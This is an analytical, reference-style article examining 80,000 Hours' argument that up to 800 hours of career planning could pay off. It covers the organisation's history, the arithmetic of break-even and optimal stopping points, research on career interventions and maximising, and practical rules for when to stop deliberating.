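# 80,000 Hours' advice to spend substantial time on career planning

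## What the advice says and how much time it asks for

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It began in Oxford in 2011 and now publishes a career guide, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people one-on-one. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. The organisation argues that a career is so long that up to 800 hours of planning, meaning time spent deciding what work to do, would be worthwhile if it made the career just 1% better.

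If the 1% assumption is right, 800 hours is the most time that planning could be worth, but 80,000 Hours doesn't present it as a target. It usually asks readers to spend between an hour and a weekend or two, though the total is much larger if trying out jobs counts as planning.

### Origins, editions and readers

Benjamin Todd, one of the founders, describes how 80,000 Hours began in *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to the 2026 edition of its guide. As a student of physics and philosophy at Oxford, he found plenty of advice on how to land a job but very little on which jobs were worth having. Then he heard the ethicist Toby Ord present studies on the cost of saving lives in different countries. Some treatments could save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than others, and Todd concluded that careers might differ by similar amounts. Through Ord he met Will MacAskill, then a PhD student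 in philosophy, who was asking the same questions. In 2011 the two gave a lecture to about 30 people. Five decided to change their plans completely, and several asked for an organisation.

Donations have funded 80,000 Hours since then. In 2015 it was one of the first nonprofits to go through the startup accelerator Y Combinator. It now has over 50 staff and counts more than 3,000 people who say they changed career path because of its advice. It is also a common way into effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. When 80,000 Hours announced the 2026 book, it cited a survey in which it was the biggest single entry point to the movement.

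80,000 Hours self-published the first book version of its career guide as *80,000 Hours* (Todd, 2016). In 2019 it set the guide aside in favour of a more sober series called Key Ideas (80,000 Hours, 2023). Staff expected total reading time to fall somewhat, but thought the new series would suit the people most likely to change careers. Reading time fell more than they expected, and their user survey suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely to have used the old guide. So they rewrote the guide and relaunched it in September 2023. Penguin Random House published the latest revision as a trade book in May 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the publisher hopes for about 200,000 readers within two years, compared with about 60,000 for the self-published book.

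Todd wrote the first book mainly for students and recent graduates in their 20s. 80,000 Hours' 2023 introduction, *Why should I read this guide?*, describes a narrower audience of people who have a degree or are working towards one, mostly in rich English-speaking countries, and who are secure enough to make helping the world a serious goal. Todd revised the 2026 edition for people switching careers in mid-career as well. Age matters to the argument because a 20-year-old has nearly all of their working hours ahead of them.

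### The number and the claim

The 80,000-hour figure comes from working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It is a round number, and slightly low for someone in steady work. In a note to its 2026 introduction, 80,000 Hours cites American survey data in which employed adults work about 42 hours a week averaged over the whole year, which would come to about 87,000 hours over 40 years. People who work part-time or take long breaks will have fewer hours.

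80,000 Hours has reworded its claim about planning several times. In the 2016 book, Todd wrote that making a career "just 1% higher impact, or 1% more enjoyable" would justify spending up to 1% of it on planning, which is 800 hours, or five months of full-time work. In the next sentence he promised to take "little more than a weekend". On the Key Ideas page, 80,000 Hours hedged the claim, writing that "in theory" it would be worth spending up to 800 hours, and "hopefully, we'll be a lot faster."

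The oddest version of the advice is on the sign-up page for the email course *How to plan a high-impact career*, where 80,000 Hours says it would be worth spending "799 of those hours just planning". If planning makes an 80,000-hour career 1% better, it breaks even at 800 hours, so 799 hours of planning would leave a net gain of only one hour. On the same page, the organisation adds that it thinks the rewards of good planning are much larger than 1%.

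The 2023 edition is the exception, because its web introduction mentions the 80,000 hours but not the 800. In the blurb for the audio version of *The 80000 Hours Career Guide*, Todd (2023) asked people only to "spend one or two of those hours on this guide". The larger figure returned in 2026, when 80,000 Hours wrote that if people could use their 80,000 hours 1% better, it would be worth spending "up to 800 hours", or 20 weeks of full-time work, figuring out how. It added in brackets that the guide is a lot shorter.

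The 800 (or 799) hours figure always appears alongside a promise to be quicker, so it reads more like a reason to take planning seriously than an instruction. What improves by 1% also changes, from impact or enjoyment in 2016 to the looser "use those hours just 1% better" in 2026. Whether the calculation holds under any of these readings is a separate question.

### How long the planning formats take

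80,000 Hours suggests on the guide's landing page that readers spend "just a couple" of their hours on the guide. A caption in the 2026 introduction gives the reading time as five hours, which is more plausible for a book of well over 300 pages. 80,000 Hours recommends filling in the accompanying worksheet, its *Career planning template*, by guessing at all the answers "over an afternoon" and then returning to whichever parts seem worth more time. It suggested that readers of the Key Ideas page take a weekend to reflect and explore.

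The eight-week course is longer. 80,000 Hours, in its *Career planning series*, calls a couple of hours a week ideal, though it also lets readers do a rough pass over everything in one weekend. A newsletter piece, 80,000 Hours' *The quick, medium, and long versions of career planning*, gives the course as eight hours or more. It also lists an annual check-up of 30 to 60 minutes, and one to three hours for getting one-on-one help from the team. If an afternoon is four hours and a weekend is sixteen, the formats compare like this:

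| Format | Hours | Share of 80,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Annual career review | 0.5–1 | about 0.001% |
| One-on-one advice | 1–3 | 0.001–0.004% |
| Reading the guide | 2–5 | 0.003–0.006% |
| First draft of the planning template | about 4 | 0.005% |
| Weekend of reflection | about 16 | 0.02% |
| Eight-week course | 8–16 | 0.01–0.02% |
| *Ceiling under the 1% assumption* | *800* | *1%* |

The ceiling on planning time is 50 times as long as the longest planning format. Even an hour-long annual review, done every year for 40 years, would take 40 hours, or 0.05% of an 80,000-hour career.

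In one line of the template, 80,000 Hours suggests a longer effort, writing that career decisions often affect years of a person's life, "so they are worth spending at least a few weeks researching." Three full-time weeks would be 120 hours, or 0.15% of an 80,000-hour career, but the organisation doesn't specify full-time, and a few weeks of evenings would be far less. Near the end of the template, it congratulates readers on having "probably put more thought into your plan than 98%+ of people", but offers no data for that figure. If the figure is anywhere near right, most people do very little career planning, and even an afternoon would be a large increase.

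### The planning process, step by step

The template is a document with blank boxes, which the reader fills in roughly from the distant future back to next week. *How to make your career plan*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, gives the example of Megan Cansfield, who had majored in Chinese studies and was studying in Beijing when a classmate pointed her to the organisation.

**Problems.** After noting four to eight things they want from a job, readers list the two to five global problems that seem most pressing to work on, such as pandemics or nuclear war. They can use the list of someone whose judgement they trust, or do their own research. 80,000 Hours tells people early in their careers not to worry if they feel very unsure about which problems to choose. Cansfield chose risks involving both AI and conflict between great powers.

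**Long-term options.** The reader then makes a long list of roles to aim for over 3 to 20 years and cuts it to between two and seven. The organisation calls the problems and roles together a "vision". Cansfield's vision was to become an expert in international relations and advise on international agreements about AI.

To judge which roles are within reach, readers can take stock of their career capital. *Career capital* defines this as anything a person accumulates that puts them in a better position to make a difference or find a fulfilling career. It consists of skills, contacts, credentials, savings and, since 2023, character. According to 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023), the earlier guide told readers to gather broadly transferable career capital, for instance in consulting. The organisation changed this advice to "get good at something useful"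 because it came to think the earlier version might lead people to neglect more specialised experience that the most impactful jobs call for.

A **next step** is a job, course or project that will typically last one to three years. 80,000 Hours asks readers to think of at least ten and keep the best five to ten. They can work backwards, by asking people in a field how someone with their background could advance quickly, or forwards, from openings they come across. Cansfield did both. Working backwards led her to think tank internships and fellowships, and working forwards led her to an advertisement for a Chinese social media analyst at the US embassy in Beijing, a job she got. 80,000 Hours wants readers to spend most of their planning energy on next steps, because jobs within one path vary so much that comparing paths in the abstract is of little use.

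80,000 Hours advises readers to make a Plan A, a Plan B and a Plan Z. Plan A is the route the reader would most like to take, Plan B is the nearby alternatives, and Plan Z is a temporary fallback that pays the bills. The scheme comes from a book by Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Cansfield's Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations. If Plan Z would be unacceptable, the reader is supposed to change Plan A and build a safety net first.

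80,000 Hours advises readers who have drafted a career plan to write down what they are least sure of, then rank the items by how easy each is to resolve and how much the answer would change the plan. These uncertainties tend to be mundane. The examples in *How to find the right career for you* are whether an application would succeed and whether the pay would cover a student loan.

Readers then investigate the top items, starting with those that take the least effort, and show the plan to friends or people in the field. 80,000 Hours advises ending the investigation when the best-guess next steps "stop changing dramatically", even if the plan still feels uncertain.

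Finally, the reader sets a date to review the plan, by default in about a year, or sooner if they expect something informative, such as an exam result.

### Desk research and career tests

The investigation step covers two very different activities. Desk research is planning by reading, reflecting and comparing options without trying them. A career test is a project, application, internship or job that someone takes on partly to learn whether a path suits them. (80,000 Hours calls these "cheap tests" when they are small. It uses "career tests" for personality and interest quizzes, which it thinks little of.)

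The organisation puts hours on both. In its guide to finding a fitting career, 80,000 Hours describes a ladder that a reader climbs one rung at a time, re-evaluating after each:

1. Read about the job and ask a chatbot what it is like (2–5 hours).
2. Speak to someone who does it (2 hours).
3. Ask a friend for an outside view (2 hours).
4. Speak to three more people in the field and read a book or two (20 hours).
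5. Do a project of one to four weeks, which can simply mean applying for jobs.
6. Only then take on a commitment of 2 to 24 months, such as an internship or graduate study.

The first four rungs take 26 to 29 hours in total and are all desk research, if talking to an economist counts as research rather than as trying economics. The fifth takes 40 to 160 hours at full-time pace. The sixth takes about 330 to 4,000 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year. A reader who completes the ladder for one career could spend less than 0.04% of their 80,000 hours on desk research and over 5% on tests.

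80,000 Hours prefers the tests. It warns against working out a career by reflection alone, and the 2023 version of its planning chapter, *How to make your career plan*, describes people agonising over long-term paths when a few applications would have made the next step obvious. For evidence, it relies on a meta-analysis of the methods employers use to predict job performance. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to going with one's gut, correlate with later performance at only 0.19, and matching people to jobs by their interests correlates at 0.24. These figures are decent evidence against introspection and quizzes, but the meta-analysis is weaker support for trying the work, because short samples of the real job correlate at 0.33, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. Finding out what a job demands and rating oneself against it honestly,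 which is mostly desk research, may do about as well as a brief trial. All of these correlations are also low (0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance), and they describe employers choosing among applicants rather than people choosing among careers.

None of the wordings of the 800-hour claim makes clear which activities it covers. "Just planning", on the course page, sounds like desk research, and hardly anyone following the organisation's own formats would do close to 800 hours of that. "Figuring out", in the 2026 introduction, could include trying out jobs, in which case a single six-month internship, at about 1,000 hours, would exceed the 800-hour maximum. But an intern also earns money, builds career capital and does some useful work, so most of those hours aren't spent on planning in the way that hours of reading are. Ordinary jobs are even harder to classify.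 80,000 Hours suggests thinking of much of a career as a series of experiments lasting 6 to 24 months each, and if all of those counted as planning, much of a person's working life would too.

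## The arithmetic behind the 1% claim

80,000 Hours usually makes its argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, and an hour of planning uses up one of them.
2. At least one career open to the reader is 1% better than the one they would otherwise have.
3. Planning gets the reader into that career.

If all three premises are true, planning is worth the time as long as it takes less than about 800 hours. The reasoning is valid, but each premise needs checking, and the conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

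### The break-even point

Suppose someone has H hours of work left and spends p of them planning, achieving nothing else in that time. They then work the remaining H − p hours at 1 + g times the value they would otherwise have produced, where g is the proportional gain. The cost of planning cancels its whole benefit when (H − p)(1 + g) = H. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = H × g / (1 + g)

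With an 80,000-hour career and a 1% gain, planning breaks even at about 792 hours. The organisation's figure of 800 comes from multiplying 80,000 by 1% without then dividing by 1.01, which ignores that the planning hours don't get any better. The error is minor for small gains, but spending the 799 hours given on the course page would leave the planner about seven hours behind instead of one hour ahead.

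The difference between H × g and the full formula matters a lot for large gains. If planning doubled the value of a career, H × g would be the entire career, leaving no time to work. The full formula gives half the career. 80,000 Hours uses that figure in *Career exploration*, an article on how long to keep trying different paths, where it writes that finding a path twice as good would theoretically justify searching for up to half a career. For a path ten times as good, the break-even point is 36 years out of 40.

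The gain can also be an average over several possible results. A 1% chance of finding a career twice as good is worth as much, in expectation, as a certain improvement of 1%, and so is a 1-in-900 chance of finding one ten times as good. 80,000 Hours uses "information value" to mean the chance of finding something better multiplied by how much better it is. Seen this way, 1% is a modest assumption. But if the whole 1% comes from a 1-in-100 chance of doubling, 99 out of 100 people who plan for 792 hours will lose that time without finding a better career.

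### The best stopping point

Someone who plans until the break-even point ends up no better off than if they hadn't planned at all. The best stopping point, after which another hour of planning takes away more than it adds, comes earlier because the first few hours usually teach the most. For example, one conversation with a barrister can be enough to rule out the bar, but a thirtieth article about legal careers will mostly repeat the earlier ones.

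Here is an invented example, with numbers that come from no data at all. Say that h hours of planning improve a career by 5% × (1 − e^(−h/40)). The improvement climbs quickly, reaches 63% of its maximum after 40 hours and levels off just below 5%. For an 80,000-hour career, the results are as follows, with the net gain in hours of work at the old quality:

| Hours of planning | Improvement | Net gain |
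|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1,300 |
| 40 | 3.2% | 2,490 |
| 80 | 4.3% | 3,380 |
| 182 | 4.9% | 3,770 |
| 800 | 5.0% | 3,160 |
| 3,810 | 5.0% | 0 |

Planning pays best at about 182 hours. It breaks even only near 3,810, which is almost two years of full-time work.

In this example, planning too little loses more value than planning too much. Stopping after a weekend forgoes about 2,460 hours' worth of value, while continuing to 800 hours forgoes about 610. That favours 80,000 Hours' general message, but it depends on the assumption that planning can add up to 5%. If it could never add more than 1%, the best stopping point would be about 119 hours, and someone who planned for 792 hours would gain nothing overall.

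The best stopping point depends much more on how fast people learn than on how much is at stake. Cutting the maximum gain from 5% to 1% only moved it from 182 hours to 119. If learning were ten times slower (with 400 in place of 40 in the exponent), it would move from 182 hours to about 900. So although the length of a career is a good reason to do some planning, it is a poor guide to how much. A better guide is whether the last few hours changed the plan, which is roughly the stopping rule 80,000 Hours gives.

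### What an hour of planning costs

The calculation assumes that each hour of planning takes the place of one average hour of work. A student on a long summer break gives up much less, perhaps an evening of television, and keeps all 80,000 working hours. A senior researcher who plans during the working day gives up more. The 800-hour ceiling rises to 3,200 if the student's hour is worth a quarter of an average working hour, and falls to 267 if the researcher's is worth three. The best stopping point changes much less. In the invented example, with the same number of hours left to improve, it would be about 240 hours for the student and 140 for the researcher.

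Todd included enjoyment in his 2016 wording. Planning reduces enjoyment by whatever pleasure it displaces, which could be none for someone who likes thinking about their future.

Planning can have a larger downside if it delays someone's career. 80,000 Hours warns that some chances to do good won't last, and that fast-moving technologies get harder to influence with time (AI is the obvious case). Some careers are also hard to re-enter. Someone who leaves academia after a PhD will struggle to return, so a year spent exploring elsewhere may set them back by far more than a year. These risks come mostly from testing careers, though. Desk research fits into evenings alongside a job or a degree, and a hundred hours of it need not delay anything.

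A bigger problem is the use of 80,000 hours in the calculation. On the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), Todd admitted that his organisation's name is "a little bit misleading", because a career is a series of next steps and not a single decision. According to 80,000 Hours, the typical 25- to 34-year-old changes jobs every three years. If a plan affects only the next three years, or about 6,000 hours, a 1% gain would justify at most 59 hours of planning.

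Early jobs arguably shape later ones through the skills and contacts they bring, so a career plan would affect somewhere between 6,000 and 80,000 working hours. Even 1% of the low figure is 60 hours, enough for every planning format that 80,000 Hours offers, the longest of which takes about 16 hours.

### How much one person's options differ

80,000 Hours thinks that 1% is far too low. *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, which it stopped updating in 2023, argues that the differences between career options multiply. Someone who moves to a problem where extra effort achieves three times as much, and to a role where they contribute three times as much, has nine times the impact. Tenfold gains in the problem, the role and the person's fit would together make a thousandfold gain. The article adds that an option is rarely better in every respect and that very large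 estimates tend to shrink on closer inspection. It concludes that a tenfold improvement is "often achievable" and that a hundredfold one sometimes is.

The original evidence comes from global health. In 80,000 Hours' *Introduction* to the 2026 guide, Todd describes polls about how much better the best charities are at saving lives than the average one. The public guesses about 50% better, while global health experts say about 100 times better. He infers that ten years at one of the most effective organisations in an area could achieve as much as 1,000 years at a typical one.

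Todd was more cautious when he went through the data himself, in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). His starting point was a World Bank comparison of 107 health programmes in poor countries, which Toby Ord had analysed in 2013. The top 2.5% of programmes prevented about 52 times as much illness per dollar as the median programme, but only 11 times as much as the mean. The mean is the fairer comparison, because it is what someone picking at random would get on average. Todd found similar patterns in American social policy, climate policy and schooling in poor countries. (About a fifth of the American social programmes did more harm than good, which is another reason to choose carefully.)

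After allowing for error in the estimates, Todd put the best measurable programmes at 3 to 10 times the mean. He expected the spread to be 2 to 10 times larger if it included work whose results can't be measured in advance. Multiplying the two ranges gives 6 to 100, so the hundredfold difference in the 2026 guide is at the top of what his review supports. He concluded that the world in general underrates these differences, though fans of effective altruism may overrate them.

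Differences between charities may not translate directly into differences between careers. A donor can give to any of the 107 programmes, but a job-seeker can only choose among the jobs they can get and do well, which tend to be similar. Cost-effectiveness also seems to vary less within a narrower set of options. Among British education programmes, the best were only 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean. The value of taking a job also depends on who would have done it otherwise. On EconTalk, Todd pointed out that medical schools have a fixed number of places, so if one student turns a place down, someone nearly as good will take it. The same must be true of jobs at an excellent charity with many good applicants.

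As evidence for differences in fit, 80,000 Hours cites a study in which the top 10% of performers in a field made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On those figures, the average person in the top 10% contributes about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. But this compares different people, and one person's options differ that much only if they would be a star in one field and below average in another. That surely happens, but the study doesn't measure how often.

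One good reply is that anyone with a salary can donate part of it, so the differences between charities apply to them directly. As a lower bound, Todd said on the podcast that an average American graduate earns about $70,000 a year, and that 10% of that could double the income of several of the world's poorest households. But this is an argument for spending an afternoon choosing a charity, and not much of an argument for hundreds of hours of career planning.

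The other, more general reply is that the calculation requires a gain of only 1%, and a person's realistic options are unlikely to all be within 1% of each other. Most people could name two jobs within their reach that differ by more than that in pay alone. Even if 80,000 Hours has exaggerated the spread tenfold, this premise is still well supported.

### Whether planning finds the better option

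The evidence is thinnest here. Psychologists have run many trials of career counselling, workshops and courses, which *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) pooled in a meta-analysis. These trials mainly measured psychological outcomes, such as how decided people are and how confident they feel about making a career decision. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 14 studies with 1,721 participants, also covers psychological outcomes. A course could make people much more confident about a mediocre choice, so neither meta-analysis shows whether participants ended up in better jobs, let alone whether they did more good.

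The 2017 results give some hints about what kind of planning to do. According to CDAA's *What is best practice in careers education?*, a review for Australian career practitioners, three ingredients stood out: support from a counsellor, clarifying one's values and learning how career decisions work. 80,000 Hours offers versions of all three. The review includes the caveat that these results only partly replicated an earlier analysis, which had identified five other ingredients.

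An improvement of 1% would be almost impossible to detect. If lifetime earnings had a standard deviation of half the average, a trial would need nearly 40,000 people in each group, followed for their whole careers, to have a good chance of detecting a 1% rise. The lack of direct evidence therefore doesn't count for much against the premise, though it does mean that the 1% is a guess and will probably remain one.

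80,000 Hours also cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, reported in *Heads or Tails* (2020). Levitt set up a website where people stuck on a decision could flip a virtual coin to decide, and surveyed them two and six months later. According to 80,000 Hours, 22,500 people flipped the coin, and making an important change raised happiness by 2.2 points on a 10-point scale.

Both numbers match the published paper, but they come from different samples. The 22,511 usable flips include ones about tattoos and hair dye, and only about 8,000 concerned important matters such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. The 2.2-point gain applies to the important questions at six months, for which Levitt had 2,874 responses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. At two months the estimated gain was 0.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

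People whose coin flip favored an important change were only 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose flip went against it. The difference in happiness between the two groups was therefore only about a quarter of a point, which Levitt scaled up to estimate the effect on people whose decision the coin changed. The technique is reasonable, but the result describes people so torn that they would decide by coin flip, most of them young, educated *Freakonomics* fans. The estimates for single questions are also less reliable. The estimated gain was zero for going back to school and 5.2 points for quitting a job, which is hard to believe when the average respondent was already at about 7 out of 10.

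The main difficulty in applying Levitt's study to career planning is that he randomised what people did, not how long they thought about it. His happiness analysis also excludes the questions closest to choosing a career, such as what to major in, because the options differ from person to person. His results suggest that people who have been hesitating over a big change tend to wait too long. If anything, this counts against more deliberation, since a coin toss takes almost no time. The best argument for planning based on Levitt's results is that some people could gain a lot by leaving their current path, and a yearly review might prompt them to do it.

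### Whether the gain is a number at all

Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts EconTalk, has a more basic objection. When he interviewed Todd in May 2026, he praised the attempt to measure impact but complained that utilitarian approaches favour whatever can be measured. If Jeff Bezos had only ever sold cheap books, he would have saved no lives, but Roberts thought the pleasure he gave readers would still be no small thing. Roberts also said that what we know about careers comes from other people, who may enjoy different work than we do, and remarked near the end that "Sometimes thinking about it doesn't help so much."

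Roberts (2022) had already made the case at length in *Wild Problems*. Wild problems are big decisions that data and calculation can't settle, such as whether to marry or have children. He includes taking up or changing a career, as he explained in Pino's *Russ Roberts Says There's More to Life Than Maximizing Utility* (2023), an interview for *National Review*. One of his reasons is that people can't imagine what an unfamiliar life would be like for them, and other people's experience of it may mislead them. Petrovich (2023), reviewing the book, calls this the imagination problem. Another reason is the vampire problem, which Roberts borrows from the philosopher L.A. Paul. Nobody knows what being a vampire is like until they become one, and by then they have a vampire's tastes.

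If a career changes what a person values, it is unclear whose standard makes it "1% better", so the formula has no value for g. Roberts also does not accept that a rough number is better than none. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet, he compared people who calculate anyway to a man who drops his keys in one place but looks for them under a streetlight somewhere else because the light is good there.

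This is a serious problem for the claim about enjoyment but a much smaller one for the claim about impact, because the number of children a vaccine programme saves doesn't depend on how its manager's tastes have changed. Careers are also easier to reverse than parenthood, and Roberts told Todd that nobody needs to feel locked into one. It is unclear how widely he means the argument to apply. The Independent Institute's *Wild Problems*, a sceptical review, points out that he never properly defines the term. He also doesn't follow the argument completely, since he told The Hub that he did some "armchair forecasting" before moving to Jerusalem to run a college.

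Todd's answer on the podcast was to "get off the armchair" and settle the deciding questions by talking to people in the field or applying for jobs, as his guide recommends. A few weeks of the work will teach someone things that reading couldn't, which at least partly addresses the difficulty of imagining an unfamiliar job. But the vampire problem remains, because a short trial can't show how twenty years in a profession would change a person's values.

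## Does the advice make people think too long?

Telling people that hundreds of hours of planning could be worthwhile may encourage them to plan past the best stopping point, or to reopen a decision so often that their work suffers. 80,000 Hours has acknowledged the problem, writing in a piece on long-term plans that many of its readers "get paralysed thinking about long-term options".

People overthink career decisions in different ways. Some freeze because the choice sounds so important. Others keep reading and comparing options long after they have stopped learning much. Some already have a good job but can't stop wondering about a better one.

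### "The most important decision you'll ever make"

This phrase comes from the guide's landing page, where 80,000 Hours bases it on the number of hours in a career. Todd called career choice "the biggest decision you'll ever make" in his EconTalk interview. The press has also used the idea in headlines such as Vox's *How to make the most important choice of your life* (2026).

Luisa Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, discussed common career mistakes with Alex Lawsen, who then managed the career advisers, in an interview for the organisation. She said that if the website calls something your most important decision and you are only a little bit sure of your answer, "that does suck". Lawsen thought that people often wait until they are "reasonably sure", as they would with most decisions, without noticing that this one is unusually hard. Someone trying to prevent a global catastrophe,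 for example, may never find out whether they chose the right job.

The phrase also makes a series of next steps sound like a single decision. 80,000 Hours corrects that impression in its longer articles, but many people won't read them. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a collection of unattributed interviews about the organisation's flaws, complained that it writes as if everyone will read and digest its posts. The contributor thought people instead read the headline and come away with a much cruder message.

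There don't seem to be any figures on how many readers freeze or whether this phrase is the reason. Lawsen guessed that moral perfectionism and pressure from other people in effective altruism cause some of it. People who feel they must find the best option would probably agonise whatever the website said, though hearing that the stakes are enormous can't help.

### When desk research stops teaching

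Lawsen said that the returns to desk research fall off quickly, because people sometimes have to do a thing to find out whether they are good at it. He thought the time spent purely gathering information should very rarely reach 20% of the time spent doing the thing, and should usually be much less.

Lawsen's 20% limit applies to one commitment at a time, so the 800-hour ceiling can reach it even though 800 hours is only 1% of a career. A two-year job takes about 4,000 hours, and 20% of that is 800. Someone who spent all 800 hours on desk research before taking their first two-year job would therefore be doing as much as Lawsen thinks is almost ever justified. He was relaxed about smaller amounts. When Rodriguez admitted spending about a month deciding whether to take a 12-month role, Lawsen thought that was reasonable for someone who was mostly getting on with their current job.

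He was more worried about people who read for a couple of hours a week with no particular plan. Six months later, he said, they still don't know whether to switch careers. He would rather they set aside a weekend, tried to produce something, and saw how far they got.

Lynette Bye, a coach who considered moving into journalism, has described learning much more as her tests got closer to the real work. She first read a career profile and talked to journalists at a conference, which gave her an idea of their daily lives. Then she tried to draft a blog post every day for a week. She couldn't, but she learned little about her fit for journalism because blogging is too different. Finally she pitched articles to news outlets. Nobody replied, but she enjoyed the process and found that other people had already published every idea she had. That undermined her theory that she could do good just by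 raising awareness, and she later applied for a journalism fellowship.

Bye started with desk research, which was worth doing because it took little time and she knew almost nothing. She also describes how Kit Harris listed 50 roles, ranked them roughly, and looked closely at only the top ten. This takes some planning, but far less than researching all 50 properly.

One of the anonymous contributors had a more basic objection to careful analysis. Some of this person's worst career decisions were ones they had "thought through very carefully", weighing all the key considerations while ignoring a gut feeling that the choice would make them unhappy. The contributor thought that the organisation's tools make this mistake more likely. It is a plausible worry, but people think hardest about their hardest decisions, so we should expect some of those to go badly anyway. Another contributor had nearly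 the opposite complaint, that readers take the advice "as gospel" when they need to think the questions through for themselves. (80,000 Hours chose the interviewees because it admires their work, so they aren't a random sample of critics.)

### Reconsidering a job that is going well

After six or seven years of work, Rodriguez had never held a job for more than 12 months. Whenever someone suggested a role that might do more good, she felt ashamed if she didn't consider it seriously. She kept changing jobs and never spent long enough on one thing to get very good at it.

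Staying in a job while looking for another has drawbacks too. Lawsen often spoke to people whose jobs seemed excellent to him but who felt terrible about them and put much of their energy into job-hunting. He compared them to a rower who turns round to watch the course constantly, and who would get further by pointing the boat roughly the right way, rowing hard for a minute, and then stopping to check.

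In practice, this means considering the options seriously, choosing one for a fixed period, and treating that choice as a strong default. When people pitch Lawsen a new job, he tells them that he will next review his options in a couple of years and that they'll have to work hard to interest him before then. He doesn't completely rule out switching sooner, which seems wise, since an exceptional job may be gone by the next review.

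### Job-seekers who want the best

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006), a well-known study, suggests that looking for the best job makes people unhappy with the one they get. The researchers followed 548 students at 11 colleges and universities who were starting their job searches in November 2001. A questionnaire measured how much each student tended to look for the best option (maximising) rather than take the first one that was good enough (satisficing). One item was about checking other radio stations while fairly happy with the current one. The researchers surveyed the students again in February and May, with response rates of 69.5% and 56%.

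Maximisers accepted jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, 20% more than the satisficers' $37,085. But they were less satisfied with those jobs, averaging 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.58 for satisficers. Many students hadn't accepted a job by May, so the main analyses of salary and satisfaction cover only about 125 people.

These results don't show that searching causes unhappiness. The researchers measured a personality trait, not hours of planning, and couldn't assign students to be maximisers or satisficers. Maximisers also felt worse from the start, scoring 0.73 points higher than satisficers in November on a scale of negative feelings such as stress and worry. In May the gap was 0.59. If months of searching were making maximisers feel worse, the gap should have grown.

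Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for how students felt in November, and those who fantasised about other jobs or wished they had pursued more options were still less satisfied. But wishing you had pursued more options is already close to being dissatisfied, and the students reported both in the same survey. It also isn't clear that maximisers searched much more. Outside the top universities, they planned to apply for more jobs (a median of 20, compared with 10), but maximising didn't significantly predict how many interviews or offers a student got.

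Later research makes the link look weaker still. Giacopelli, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance*, surveyed 237 full-time workers in the United States using several maximising scales. On the scale from which Iyengar and colleagues took their questions, maximisers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.16). On a newer scale they were slightly more satisfied (+0.20). The difference seems to come from what each scale measures:

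| Part of maximising | Correlation with job satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Difficulty deciding | −0.21 |
| Searching for alternatives | −0.08 |
| High standards | +0.28 |

The figure for searching is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the researchers measured searching with only two questions, and answers to them were weakly correlated. On this evidence, the unhappy people are those who find it hard to decide, rather than those who look widely or want a lot. The salary advantage is doubtful too, because scores on the older scale barely correlated with income (0.04).

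### Rules for stopping

In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, Gregory Lewis recommends that you stop planning when you don't expect further thought to change your view much, even if you don't feel confident, because some questions never become clear. He calls such a view resilient. For example, someone might put the chance of heads on a coin flip and the chance of rain tomorrow both at 50%. Only the coin estimate is resilient, because a weather forecast could easily change the estimate for rain.

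Lewis's main example is a person deciding whether to go to medical school. They are 60% confident that they should, and expect a gap year of reflection to move that figure by about 20 percentage points in either direction. That gives them roughly a 30% chance of changing their mind, so the year may be worth taking. At the end of it they are slightly less confident, at 58%, but expect another year to move the figure by only 5 points. Lewis says they should then go ahead with medical school, because the chance that a second year would change their mind is only about 6%.

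Lewis gives a probability distribution for each year, so we can calculate the value of waiting. If the person's confidence is well calibrated, the first gap year raises their chance of choosing correctly from 60% to about 69%. The second raises it by only a quarter of a percentage point. Assuming a 40-year career and gap years with no other benefit, the first is worth taking if the right career is at least 36% better than the wrong one, but the second isn't worth taking even if the wrong career has no value. Someone who waited until they were 90% sure would probably keep taking gap years.

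It is hard to predict how much your view will change if you keep deliberating, so Lewis suggests looking at how much it has changed so far. If talking to one employee changed your view of a job, he suggests talking to a couple more. If your notes have grown from 10 pages to 30 and your view hasn't changed, another 20 pages probably won't help. Some people's confidence in an option swings between 70% and 40% without settling, and he tells them to decide once the swings have stopped getting smaller.

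Bye, in *How much career exploration is enough?*, turns this into a weekly routine. You list your options in a spreadsheet and write down the probability that you will choose each one, adding up to 100%. While the probabilities keep changing a lot, you are still learning. Once they have held steady for several weeks and you don't expect important news, you commit to the top option, even if it is still well below 100%, and reconsider about once a year. 80,000 Hours' *How much should you research your career?*, which borrows Lewis's graphs, gives the same rule, to "aim for a stable best guess, not confidence".

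Steady numbers suggest that more of the same research is unlikely to change your mind, but another kind still might. A tenth article about teaching may have no effect on someone who would hate the job after a week in a classroom. So if the numbers have settled after nothing but reading, it makes sense to stop reading and run a career test.

Lawsen's simpler rule is to decide in advance how much research is reasonable, do that much, and then try the best option for a set period. Someone new to a field might spend a day thinking and a week trying it before deciding whether to give it another three weeks, while he and Rodriguez, who were further along, would commit for a couple of years. Fixing the amount of research in advance suits anxious people because they don't have to judge, while worrying, whether they have done enough. But nobody knows beforehand how fast they will learn. Treating the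 amount as a maximum, and stopping early if Bye's numbers settle, solves most of this problem.

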